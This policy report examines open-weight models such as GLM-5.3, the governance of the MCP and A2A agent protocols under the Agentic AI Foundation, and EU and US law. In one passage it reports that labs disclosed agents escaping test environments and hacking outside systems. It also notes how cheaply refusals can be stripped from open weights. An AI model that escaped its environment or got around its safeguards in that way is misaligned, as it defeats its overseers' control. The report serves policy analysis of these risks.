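With a closed model, outside researchers can usually only send requests and read the replies, on the provider's terms. With the weights, they can examine the calculations inside the model, change them, and see how its behaviour changes. They can repeat a test on exactly the same model a year later, even if the developer has since replaced it. They can also run the model on their own machines, so a hospital could test it on patient records without sending those records to another company.

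Open weights also let more people look for problems. Within about two months of GLM-5.3's release, the US and Japanese governments, a competitor and a testing company had all examined it. Bengio and colleagues think this makes somebody more likely to find a harmful flaw, but agree that nothing guarantees it. Heartbleed supports that qualification.

Studying how to protect open models also requires access to weights, because researchers have to retrain a model to test whether its safety training survives. The same access helps attackers. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers may be able to use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, where monitoring would make the search harder. Publishing one company's model can therefore make another company's closed model less secure.

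### How far open models trail closed ones

The danger of releasing an open-weight model depends partly on how it compares with the best closed models. To estimate the gap, researchers usually find an older closed model with similar scores and count the months between the two releases. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. On short cyber tasks, it performed like Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier in February. On longer simulated attacks, it performed like Opus 4.5, released seven months earlier in November 2025.

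CAISI also judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities to be similar to those of Opus 4.6. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into an index of general ability and has a separate index for cyber skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on the cyber index.

| Source | Date | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | February 2026 | General ability | Less than 1 year |
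| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, on average since January | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber skills of GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Cyber skills of GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber skills of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The groups used different tests, so the table does not show that the cyber gap grew between July and October. AISI's earlier results are a better guide to the trend. AISI found a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so by its measure the gap has narrowed.

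These estimates also show how much time a closed lab can gain by restricting a dangerous model. Anthropic gave defenders Mythos Preview in April, and a rival model with similar capabilities could be downloaded by about the end of August. Nathan Lambert, an AI expert quoted by traeai, called GLM-5.3 a step towards the "inevitable proliferation of very strong cyber capabilities". If he is right, withholding weights gives defenders a few months' head start, which is still worth having if they use it to fix their software.

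### Marginal risk with invented numbers

The harm an open-weight release adds should be judged by comparing the model with the tools criminals already had, not with closed models they couldn't use. Criminals could not freely use Mythos Preview, so it did little to raise that baseline.

Suppose 1,000 people try to break into companies' computers each year. All the numbers in this example are invented. With existing tools, 200 of them succeed. After a new open-weight model comes out, 260 succeed:

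marginal risk = 260 − 200 = 60 successful attacks a year

The model raised the number of successful attacks by 30%, from the 200 that would have succeeded anyway to 260. If every attacker used it, a headline writer might blame it for all 260. A defender of the model might stress that only 6% of the attackers needed it.

The result also depends on what else changes:

- If the model makes hacking so easy that 1,500 people try, and 26% of them succeed, there are 390 successful attacks. The release has added 190.
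- If companies use the same model to repair their software, and only 180 attackers succeed, the marginal risk is −20.
- If another lab would have published an equally good model four months later, the release adds only four months of extra attacks, or 60 × 4/12 = 20.

Anthropic's argument is close to the first case and Nvidia's to the second. Neither company has published the figures needed to decide between the two cases. Those figures would be very hard to collect, since successful attackers don't report which tools they used.

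The third case is convenient for developers because each can argue that a rival was about to release something similar. If they all publish for that reason, all of the harm happens, but no single release seems to have caused much of it.

### How small increases add up

Now suppose that five models come out one after another, and each raises the number of successful attacks by 5% over the level before it. The total grows like compound interest:

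200 × 1.05⁵ ≈ 255

That is an increase of about 28%. No single release adds more than about 12 attacks, an increase a reviewer might well accept, but together the releases add 55, almost as many as the single release in the first example.

Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Kimi K3 followed in July, and CAISI found that it was better than GLM-5.2 at developing exploits, with a score of 32% on ExploitBench. When GLM-5.3 came out in August, a reviewer would have found a smaller increase in this ability by comparing the new model with Kimi K3 than with GLM-5.2.

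One remedy is to compare every release with what was available on a fixed date, as well as with the latest rival. For instance, a reviewer might ask how much more attackers could do with GLM-5.3 than they could in January 2026. This would show the accumulated increase, but not whose release to stop, because each developer could still blame the others.

### What carries over to protocols

Several of these arguments apply to protocols with little change. The maintainers of MCP cannot recall copies of its specification or SDKs, just as Z.ai cannot recall GLM-5.3. They cannot choose their users, since an open source licence may not exclude anyone. Users get fixes only when they install them. A flaw in a popular SDK, like a flaw in a popular model, ends up in every product that includes it.

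Marginal risk is a useful test for protocols too. When OX Security criticised the way MCP's SDKs start programs, the best reply was that other developer tools had done the same for years. The worry about accumulation applies to that reply, since the developers of each new tool can cite earlier tools as precedent.

### Where the comparison fails

The largest difference is the cost of replacing what the publisher withholds. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to Bengio and colleagues. Most criminals cannot pay that, so they would have to steal a model or use a weaker one if every developer withheld its weights. In the Agora experiment, two agents negotiated a message format and wrote the code to use it for $0.043. If Google had never published A2A, two dishonest agents could have invented a private format for a few cents, or written to each other in English.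 Withholding a protocol therefore does almost nothing to stop people who want to conspire.

A private format can't replace a common protocol, however, because it connects only two parties, while a program that uses MCP can connect to thousands of servers whose owners its developers have never dealt with. Publishing a protocol gives attackers the same reach as everyone else. But server operators can limit that reach by requiring a login or refusing to connect, and Mastodon server operators refused to connect to Gab. Someone who has a stolen or altered model can use it without anyone else's cooperation.

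For the same reason, an attacker gains less by removing a protocol's safeguards than by removing a model's. Removing the refusals from GLM-5.3 gives the attacker a model that refuses less, but if the attacker deletes the login step from an A2A client, a properly configured agent will reject the client. The protection fails only where the other side does not check the login, as with many of the MCP servers that researchers have tested.

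Protocols are also easier to check by reading. A person who reads a specification can work out what a conforming program should do and write an automatic test for it. A model's weights are a very long list of numbers, so nobody can read them and work out how the model will respond to a request. Outsiders have to experiment, and they may miss a behaviour they don't think to test. The "many eyes" argument is therefore stronger for a specification than for weights.

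Because of these differences, the case against publishing a model like GLM-5.3 gives little reason to keep an agent protocol secret. Secrecy would barely hinder attackers, and it would deprive outsiders of the document they need to build monitors and find faults. The decision is harder for model weights, because withholding them keeps a capability from some attackers for some months.

### An open model on an open protocol

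The harder case is an agent that combines the two. Suppose a swindler sets up a fake hotel whose booking agent uses A2A to take deposits from travellers' assistants. If the agent runs on a closed model, the model's provider processes every request, so it might notice the instruction to invent rooms and close the account. It could also respond to a police request. This protection is limited, since the swindler might word the instructions innocently or divide the work among several providers, but at least one company outside the fraud has a chance to notice it.

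If the swindler runs a downloaded model on their own computer, no such company exists. A2A has no central operator either, so nobody can watch all of the agent's conversations or shut it down. Neither the model's developer nor the protocol's maintainers would know that the fake hotel exists.

Some points of control remain. Large models need expensive hardware, and many people rent it from cloud companies, which can close an account after a complaint even if they don't inspect what their customers run. The swindler also needs a web address and a way to receive money. And the fraud depends on the travellers' assistants, which can keep a readable log of every message, warn other assistants and refuse further dealings. An open protocol helps because the assistants' owners can read the messages without decoding them first.

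These controls are weakest when an agent doesn't need willing partners. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that shortly before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers disclosed cases of agents escaping from test environments and hacking outside systems. A lab that discovers this can switch off its own closed model. If an agent running on downloaded weights did the same from a private computer, the victims could block its connections, but only the owner, or someone who found the machine, could switch it off.

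## The Agentic AI Foundation: who decides what an open protocol says

Neither A2A nor MCP has a central operator who could shut down a swindler's booking agent, but someone decides what the next version of each protocol will require. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which the Linux Foundation set up in December 2025, has hosted both protocols since August 2026. Its largest funders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which all sell products that use the protocols.

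### What a licence leaves with the founder

An open source licence lets anyone copy a protocol's code and change the copy, but it doesn't give them a say in the original. Manik Surtani, the foundation's chief technology officer, made this point in an October 2026 speech that McDaniel summarises. MCP began at Anthropic, and goose, an open source agent, began at the payments company Block. Both companies had published their code, but they still controlled the trademarks and the roadmaps.

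A trademark's owner decides which software may use the name. Whoever appoints the maintainers decides whose changes go into the official code, and whoever writes the roadmap decides which problems come first. A hotel that disliked the official version of MCP could fork it, but the fork would be of little use if every traveller's assistant used the original. Surtani expects control of a protocol to become more valuable as agents do more of people's shopping, because the protocol can influence which services get the business.

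### How the two protocols arrived

Linux Foundation (2025) announced the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) on 9 December 2025 with three projects: MCP, goose, and OpenAI's AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents. A2A was already a separate Linux Foundation project. Google had transferred the specification, SDKs and developer tools to it in June 2025, and its founders also included Amazon Web Services (AWS), Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, 2025, *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation*). A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) announced the move to the AAIF in August 2026 and promised that it would protect A2A from "single-vendor constraints".

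To join the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a project needs the votes of more than half of all the members of the foundation's technical committee, according to the AAIF. The application then goes to the governing board. By October 2026 the foundation had ten projects.

### Fees and seats

How much a member pays largely determines what it can vote on. The Agentic AI Foundation's listed membership prices are for organisations that already belong to the Linux Foundation. Others pay up to $20,000 more.

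| Tier | Price | Say in decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000, for at most eight members | A guaranteed seat on the governing board |
| Gold | $200,000 | A part in electing someone to a shared board seat |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on staff numbers | No board seat, but members can join working groups and nominate people for committees |
| Associate | Free, for approved non-profit, academic and government bodies | No vote and no board seat |

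The founding Platinum members were AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and no Platinum places are left. At these prices, the eight pay $2.8 million in total. The 18 founding Gold members would pay $3.6 million but share one seat.

The technical committee also has one representative from each Platinum member, according to *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026). Nalley, the board chair, works for AWS. The committee meets every two weeks, and anyone may watch. Platinum members can also influence the foundation's budget and strategy, according to its *Members* page.

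Working groups are more open because members of any tier can take part, but they only draft proposals for the board and the technical committee. The board initially created seven, on subjects such as security, identity and traceability, and there were eight by October. In *A Stronger Voice*, a June post on the foundation's blog, Pineda (2026) admitted that for many members the route from wanting to contribute to doing so had "stayed foggy".

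### Who runs MCP

Six Core Maintainers and two Lead Maintainers, rather than any of these committees, write the specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Under MCP's governance rules, they serve as individuals and keep their roles if they change jobs, and no company has a reserved seat. The Lead Maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the Core Maintainers. The rules call the Lead Maintainers' role "Benevolent Dictator for Life", a common term in open source projects.

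MCP's two Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, work at Anthropic. Soria Parra co-created the protocol. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog announced Delimarsky's promotion in April, along with the appointment of a Core Maintainer from AWS. At least one other Core Maintainer works at Anthropic, and others work at OpenAI and Google.

Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced this hierarchy in July 2025, before the handover. Four days before the foundation's launch, *Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures* (Soria Parra, 2025) added rules for replacing a Lead Maintainer. If one leaves, the other chooses the successor. Soria Parra considered an open election but rejected it as slow and potentially disruptive.

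Only a Lead Maintainer may propose a change to the governance rules, and two-thirds of the Core Maintainers (six of the eight, counting the Lead Maintainers) must approve it. The current rules also require approval from LF Projects, LLC, the Linux Foundation company that now houses MCP. An outside body can therefore block changes to the rules, but Anthropic's employees still make the final decisions about the protocol itself.

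### One change, from proposal to specification

The deprecation of MCP's Logging feature in the July 2026 version shows how a change to the protocol gets approved. Contributors at a meeting suggested dropping Logging along with Sampling, which let a server request help from the client's model, and Roots, which listed the folders a server should work in.

Kurtis Van Gent, a Core Maintainer who works at Google, wrote the proposal in April 2026 and was also its sponsor, the person who manages a proposal's progress. *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* (Van Gent, 2026) argued that few programs used Roots or Sampling and that developers already had better tools for logging. The proposal needed no working prototype because it only marked existing features as deprecated. It took effect with the version of 28 July 2026. The maintainers may remove the features from any version released on or after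 28 July 2027 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

In the developer commentary *MCP Is Deprecating Sampling, Roots, and Logging*, Dumbris (2026) calls the reasoning on Logging technically sound but notes that log messages had travelled through the same authenticated channel as tool calls, which let a company keep actions and their logs in one stream. Companies that relied on this now have to build their audit trails elsewhere. Van Gent's security assessment has only one sentence on Logging, which describes "minimal security implications". That is reasonable if security means preventing attacks, but it overlooks the needs of investigators who have to explain an accident afterwards. A professional accident investigator might have raised this before the decision.

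Suppose a safety researcher now wanted the opposite change, a rule that every server must keep a record of its tool calls. Under the procedure that the Model Context Protocol project adopted in late November 2026, the proposal could fail at any of these stages:

1. **Sponsorship.** A working group has to adopt the proposal, since the Core Maintainers rarely sponsor one from outside. The group's lead can close it, subject to appeal. If no suitable group exists, the researcher can try to start one, but a new group needs the backing of two Core Maintainers or one Lead Maintainer, according to the Model Context Protocol rules for groups.
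2. **Prototype.** The researcher must supply working code that reviewers can run.
3. **The queue.** Release managers put proposals that fit the roadmap first, and logging is not one of its five named priorities.
4. **The vote.** More than half of the eight maintainers must vote in favour within seven days. Abstentions and absences do not count as support, so four people can stop a proposal without voting against it.
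5. **The veto.** The Lead Maintainers can overrule the result.
6. **The test.** Somebody must write a conformance test that covers every "must" and "should" in the new rule, or explain why a test cannot cover one.

Even a successful proposal then has to wait for a release. Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) schedules two releases a year, in March and September, and proposals must normally be complete two and a half months before each one.

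Anthropic's two Lead Maintainers can therefore block any change to MCP. They need at least three more votes to pass one, but they can choose the other voters. The new rules do at least require a public record of every vote and the reasons for the decision, whereas Van Gent's published proposal contains no vote tally.

### The case for neutral ground

The foundation's officers argue that competitors will share a protocol only if none of them can take it away. Surtani's slogan for this was "Neutral governance makes open permanent." A bank that builds its systems on MCP, for example, wants to know that Anthropic cannot suddenly redirect the project or close part of it.

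Nalley's main evidence is MCP Apps, an addition to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) that lets tools display forms and charts inside a chat. OpenAI and Anthropic developed it together and launched it in January 2026, and Nalley says MCP's move to the foundation made their collaboration possible. But MCP's index of proposals dates the proposal for MCP Apps to 21 November 2025, 18 days before the foundation's launch. The two companies therefore did not need to wait for a neutral foundation, though the prospect of one may have encouraged them.

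A2A's arrival is somewhat better evidence, because Anthropic and Google compete to sell AI models, and each has now put an important protocol into a body where the other has a seat. The foundation has also taken on work that outsiders wanted. InfoQ's *OpenAI and Anthropic Donate AGENTS.md and Model Context Protocol* quotes Willison as wanting a shared specification for sending requests to AI models, and the Agentic AI Foundation's *Projects* page now lists Open Responses, a project of roughly that kind.

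### The vendor-capture objection

Critics of such bodies worry about vendor capture, in which companies come to control the rules that affect them. AAIF's structure makes this easy. Eight companies, most of which sell AI or cloud services, fill the technical committee and have guaranteed board seats, and their employees are prominent among MCP's maintainers. Requiring better logs or stricter logins would cost several of these companies money.

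Income could be another source of bias. A Hacker News commenter quoted by InfoQ noted that foundations under the Linux Foundation earn money from events, courses and certifications, but did not see how MCP would bring in such income. A foundation that does earn money this way has a reason to promote its projects, which might make it slow to publicise their faults.

The actual decisions don't clearly show capture. Model companies were already earning money from Sampling, since it used the client's model. Dropping it might still look suspicious, because Van Gent recommends that servers buy access to a model directly, and Google sells such access. But Dumbris reports that security researchers at Palo Alto Networks had found several ways to attack Sampling.

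Vendors have sometimes accepted rules that made work for them. In July 2025, *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) proposed requiring any client that offers one-click installation of a local server to first show the user the exact command and ask for approval. The rule is now final, though Visual Studio Code and Cursor already had such dialogs. But after the foundation had taken over the protocol, it was Anthropic that turned down OX Security's proposals for safer defaults.

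The more likely problem is that nobody with a vote has much reason to propose certain rules. A record of decisions would not show this, because a proposal without a sponsor never reaches a vote.

### Who has no vote

The foundation reserves no seat for consumers, civil society groups or safety researchers. Businesses that use agents have some say. Bloomberg has a Platinum seat, and in January 2026 a Shopify executive took the seat that Gold members share. In October, the foundation announced that it had 305 member organisations and that the Gates Foundation had joined as a Gold member, so one charity helps elect the Gold representative (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Mozilla, the US standards agency NIST and several universities joined as Associates, who have no vote.

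Anthropic and OpenAI employ many safety researchers, but the seats belong to the companies. If the foundation approved it, a group representing travellers could join for free, argue its case in working groups and propose new ones, but it could not vote on the budget or on which projects to admit. MCP is slightly more open in principle, since a safety researcher who contributed for long enough could become a maintainer.

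### What the foundation can do about a harmful deployer

The foundation and its projects have influence in five main ways. The table applies each one to the swindler who runs a booking agent for a fake hotel.

| Means | What it can do | How the swindler can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults in the SDKs | Give every developer the safe setting unless they change it | Change the setting |
| Conformance tests | Check that a program's messages follow the specification | Pass the test, since a false offer can be a valid message |
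| Trademark | Stop people from passing off altered software as the official version | Use another name |
| Registry rules | Remove a server's listing | List it elsewhere or hand out its address |
| Security response | Fix a flaw that the swindler exploits | Target people who have not installed the fix |

All five work better on careless deployers than on dishonest ones. Defaults are probably the most useful, because most of the weaknesses that Kraishan found in MCP servers came from careless settings. The project also expects its top-tier SDKs to support each new version of the specification by release day, so a safer default could quickly reach a large share of developers.

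The conformance rules require each new rule in the specification to have a test that the proposal's sample implementation passes, but they don't require deployers to run it. The foundation could encourage deployers to run the tests by reserving a certification mark for programs that pass. Its membership page already mentions "conformance programs", so it may be planning something similar. A mark would help an assistant choose between unfamiliar programs, though it would certify only how a program handles messages, not whether its owner is honest.

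Trademark and registry rules would have done little about the fake postmark-mcp server. The developer had misused Postmark's name, so Postmark had a more obvious complaint than the foundation did, and the package spread through npm, which the foundation does not run. Removing a server from the official MCP registry also has limited effect. Model Context Protocol's *Update on the Next MCP Protocol Release* explains that clients can also get listings from third-party directories, which may keep entries the official registry has removed.

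The handover changed few of the answers to the five questions for MCP:

| | November 2025, under Anthropic | December 2026, under the foundation |
|---|---|---|
| What did the publisher open? | The specification, the SDKs and the proposals for changing them | The same, with a duty to record every vote |
| Who could inspect it? | Anyone | Anyone, and the public can also watch the technical committee |
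| Who could deploy it? | Anyone | Anyone |
| Who could fix or withdraw it? | The maintainers, but not other people's copies | The same |
| What stayed hidden? | Any plans that Anthropic kept to itself | Any plans that member companies keep to themselves, and talks in private channels, which the rules allow |

### Why a modified copy keeps running

MCP's contributors now release new code and specification text under the Apache License 2.0, which gives everyone permanent permission to use, change and redistribute them. The foundation could publish a later version on stricter terms, but the permission for existing copies would remain in effect.

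The foundation has no technical way to stop a copy either. MCP programs do not report to it or need a key from it, and their messages do not pass through its computers. The swindler can delete the approval dialog, the login and the logging from a copy of the code, and the foundation would have no way of knowing.

The foundation can, however, influence the programs that the swindler needs to reach. If the official SDKs refused by default to deal with agents that could not prove their identity, most travellers' assistants would reject an anonymous fake hotel without any action from their owners. Mastodon's server operators made such refusals one by one against Gab, and the default would automate them. Stopping agents that deal only with each other would take someone with legal power over the people who run them or the companies that host them.

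## EU and US law: the duties of those who release and those who deploy

The foundation cannot stop someone from running a modified copy of MCP, but governments can fine companies, ban products and prosecute fraud. The European Union's main law in this area is the AI Act of 2024, which sets a company's duties according to what its system is for and whether the company supplies the system or uses it. The United States has no comparable general law and has relied on export controls, rules for its own agencies and voluntary standards. In both the EU and the US, someone who publishes a protocol has few duties, and most duties fall on the people who build products with it or use those products.

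### A recruitment agent under the AI Act

Suppose a volunteer publishes the specification and an SDK, both under the MIT licence, for a protocol that lets job applicants' assistants exchange messages with employers' agents. A company uses the SDK to build a recruitment agent that reads applications, questions candidates or their assistants, and ranks the candidates. The Lisbon hotel buys the agent to shortlist receptionists.

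Under the Act, the company is the "provider" because it develops an AI system and sells it under its own name. The hotel is the "deployer" because it uses the system in its business. A traveller who books a holiday through an assistant is not a deployer, because the term excludes personal use.

The EU AI Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The Act probably doesn't cover a protocol specification, which is a document, or an SDK, which only reads and writes messages. A volunteer who works on them would then be neither a provider nor a deployer under the Act.

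Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. A system with a listed use can escape the high-risk rules if it only does a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs to a single format. It cannot escape if it profiles people, as a system that ranks candidates normally does. The three parties therefore have these duties:

| Party | Main duties |
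|---|---|
| Volunteer | None for the specification and SDK |
| Company | Assess and reduce risks, check the data used to train the system, write documentation and instructions, build in logging and human oversight, and register the system in an EU database |
| Hotel | Follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the agent, keep its logs, report serious incidents, tell candidates about the agent, and explain its role in a decision to a candidate who asks |

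The hotel could also take on the company's duties. If it downloaded OpenClaw, a general-purpose assistant, and told it to rank applicants, it would have given the software a high-risk purpose and would probably count as the provider of the resulting system. A small hotel that did this to save money could hardly meet those duties.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The EU published the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The delay covers AI used in employment, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). But the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI has applied since August, as the law firm COBALT and the Slovenian regulator AKOS point out.

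| Duty | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose models: documentation, copyright and safety | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, including recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
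| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The company therefore has another year to sell its agent without the logging and oversight features. An agent already on sale when the high-risk rules start will come under them only if its design later changes significantly, which gives companies a reason to launch early.

### The open-source exemptions

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act, unless someone sells the system or puts it into use as a high-risk system, it does something the Act prohibits, or it falls under the disclosure rules in Article 50. If the volunteer also published a simple open-source agent to demonstrate the protocol, the exemption would normally cover it. It would not cover the company's recruitment agent, even if the company released all of its code.

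Under Article 25(4), a company that makes a high-risk system must have a written agreement with anyone who supplies tools, components or services for it, setting out the information and technical access the supplier will give. Suppliers who offer these to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they are supplying a general-purpose AI model. The volunteer therefore owes the company no such agreement, and if the SDK has a flaw like Heartbleed, the company has to find it or answer for the consequences.

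The exemptions are for software that people give away. According to the Act's recitals, the introductory passages that guide its interpretation, a publisher who charges for a component or for related technical support should not benefit from them. Posting a component in a public repository does not count as making money from it.

### Open models and systemic risk

Article 53 of the EU AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models four duties. They must write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53(2) removes the first two duties if the model has a free and open-source licence and its weights, architecture and usage information are public.

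This exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause harm on a large scale across the EU. Their developers must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of that number is

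training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters used for each token × tokens of training text

A model that uses 40 billion parameters per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens needs about 7.2 × 10²⁴ calculations, or 72% of the threshold. The European Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but someone has to notice the danger first. The threshold is a poor guide to the risk of a model like GLM-5.3, because specialised training can add a dangerous skill with relatively little computing power.

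The threshold for treating someone who alters a model as its new provider has a similar weakness. The Commission's 2025 guidelines generally set it at a third of the computing power used for the original training. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost of stripping the safeguards from GLM-5.3 at a few thousand dollars, which buys far less computing power than that, so the person who does it would take on none of a model developer's duties.

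The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a general-purpose model from the market. This would work for a closed model, but it would not remove copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

### Logs that someone can interpret

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor the system in use. Under Article 26, the hotel must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. The company has to build the logging itself, since MCP has no standard for recording what agents do.

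The Act does not require agents to exchange messages in a readable form, and it does not list the events that a recruitment agent must record. If the agent and a candidate's assistant use Agora to negotiate a private format, the log might contain only a hash and the string "7Q". The log would record the event, but nobody could tell from it why the candidate was unsuccessful. Article 13 requires the company's instructions to explain, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs. It is best read as requiring the company to keep the description of the format too, though no court has ruled on this.

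The words "under its control" matter more when agents are opaque. If the recruitment agent uses A2A to ask another firm's agent to verify a diploma, the hotel has the answer but not the other firm's records. Article 25(4) could fill this gap, because it requires the company to agree with its suppliers on the information and access it needs. The law would then require the contracts that A2A leaves to the parties. On a strict reading, the company could not let its agent hire an unfamiliar commercial agent for a few cents.

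Six months may also be too short. If the hotel rejects a candidate in January, the candidate might learn in September that the agent marked down older applicants. By then, the hotel could lawfully have deleted the logs.

### Human oversight and disclosure

Article 14 requires the company to design the agent so that a person can understand its limits, interpret its results, override them and stop it. The hotel must assign someone with the training and authority to oversee the agent. The company can keep the agent's exact instructions from the hotel, but it must explain enough for the hotel to use the results properly. Regulators can demand the technical documentation.

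This is a real check on an opaque agent, but a manager who receives a ranked list of 400 candidates may accept the top ten without further review. Under the Act, overseers must be aware of this tendency, known as automation bias, but awareness is unlikely to be enough if the manager has only an hour for the task.

Article 50 requires the company to design an agent that interacts directly with people so that they know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. If the candidate's assistant answers all the questions, the recruitment agent deals only with another program, so the duty may not apply to that conversation. From December 2027, the hotel will have to tell the candidate about the agent anyway. This second duty does not cover a hotel's booking agent, because booking rooms is not a high-risk use. The Commission has drafted guidelines on Article 50 and on which systems count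 as high-risk, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

The answers to the five questions for the recruitment example, once the high-risk rules apply, are:

| | The volunteer's protocol | The company's recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|
| What did the publisher open? | The specification and the SDK | Nothing, though the hotel gets instructions |
| Who could inspect it? | Anyone | The company, and regulators on request |
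| Who could deploy it? | Anyone | The company's customers |
| Who could fix or withdraw it? | The volunteer could publish fixes but not recall copies | The company, and regulators could order it to withdraw the agent |
| What stayed hidden? | Who uses the protocol | The agent's exact instructions, from the hotel and candidates |

### How US export law treats published weights

The Export Administration Regulations are the main US controls on exporting civilian technology that also has military uses. They mostly do not apply to technology or software that is "published", meaning that anyone can get it and pass it on without restriction. Posting it on a public website counts as publishing, except for some encryption software. An open protocol specification clearly qualifies as published, and openly released model weights also qualify on the usual reading of the rules.

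As a result, a company offering limited access to a model can face stricter controls than one that publishes the weights. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide until 1 July. The order could take effect immediately only because Anthropic had not published the weights.

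The US government could try to require a licence before a company publishes model weights, but this might conflict with the First Amendment right to free speech. A US appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Courts have not settled whether it also protects model weights, and the case for protecting them seems weaker because people cannot read weights as they read code.

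Export law is even less useful against a model from abroad. Z.ai is on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to it, but an American who downloads GLM-5.3 is not exporting anything. Khawam argues that export controls can still work, but "only at the right chokepoints". Advanced chips are an obvious candidate, because a government can stop a shipment of hardware but not the copying of a file.

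### The House chairs' recommendations

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) describes an investigation into where the models came from, how their developers trained them and whether US companies had good American alternatives. The investigators questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

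The chairs compared the models to Huawei's network equipment, which became common in rural America before Congress paid to remove it. They think models will be harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists these among the report's 12 recommendations:

- start an American open-weight initiative
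- set a standard for establishing where a model comes from
- create an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components in an AI product
- bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure
- test Chinese models systematically

The chairs also want American developers of open-weight models to have access to federal computing resources, and they want government agencies to use those developers' products, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

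These recommendations are not binding. They would help most with dependence on a foreign supplier and with hidden faults in models that honest companies use, and much less with crime. As a warning, the report cites a series of attacks on South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used an open source Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. A ban on Chinese models in federal contracts would not have affected that attacker, though the chairs' separate proposals on sharing threat information might help banks defend themselves.

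The usefulness of a bill of materials also depends on the information used to write it. *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) reports Cisco research showing that a country-of-origin label can hide what a model was built from. An American company could train Alibaba's Qwen further and sell the result as an American model. A useful bill of materials would therefore have to trace each model's ancestry, which the company writing it may not know.

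An October order banned DeepSeek's technology from the systems of all US federal civilian agencies, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). Officials have considered a milder measure for private companies. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, reports a plan to make companies such as Airbnb, whose customer service agent uses Qwen, disclose their use of Chinese AI on their websites, though it was unclear whether the plan had much support. Remler argues in *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) that neither banning advanced Chinese models nor ignoring their risks would serve American interests.

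### NIST's work on agents

The US standards agency NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) reports that CAISI, the NIST centre that also tested GLM-5.3, leads the work on how agents connect and identify themselves and how to keep them secure. The law firm Pillsbury says CAISI planned listening sessions with people from finance, health care and education.

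NIST's cybersecurity centre has separately published a concept paper on agent identity and authorization, which cover how a system can tell which agent is calling and what that agent may do. Attribit ID, a small website on digital identity, dates the paper to 5 February and says it proposes a laboratory demonstration with commercially available products. NIST took a similar approach to monitoring TLS 1.3, and its final guide came out seven years after the protocol.

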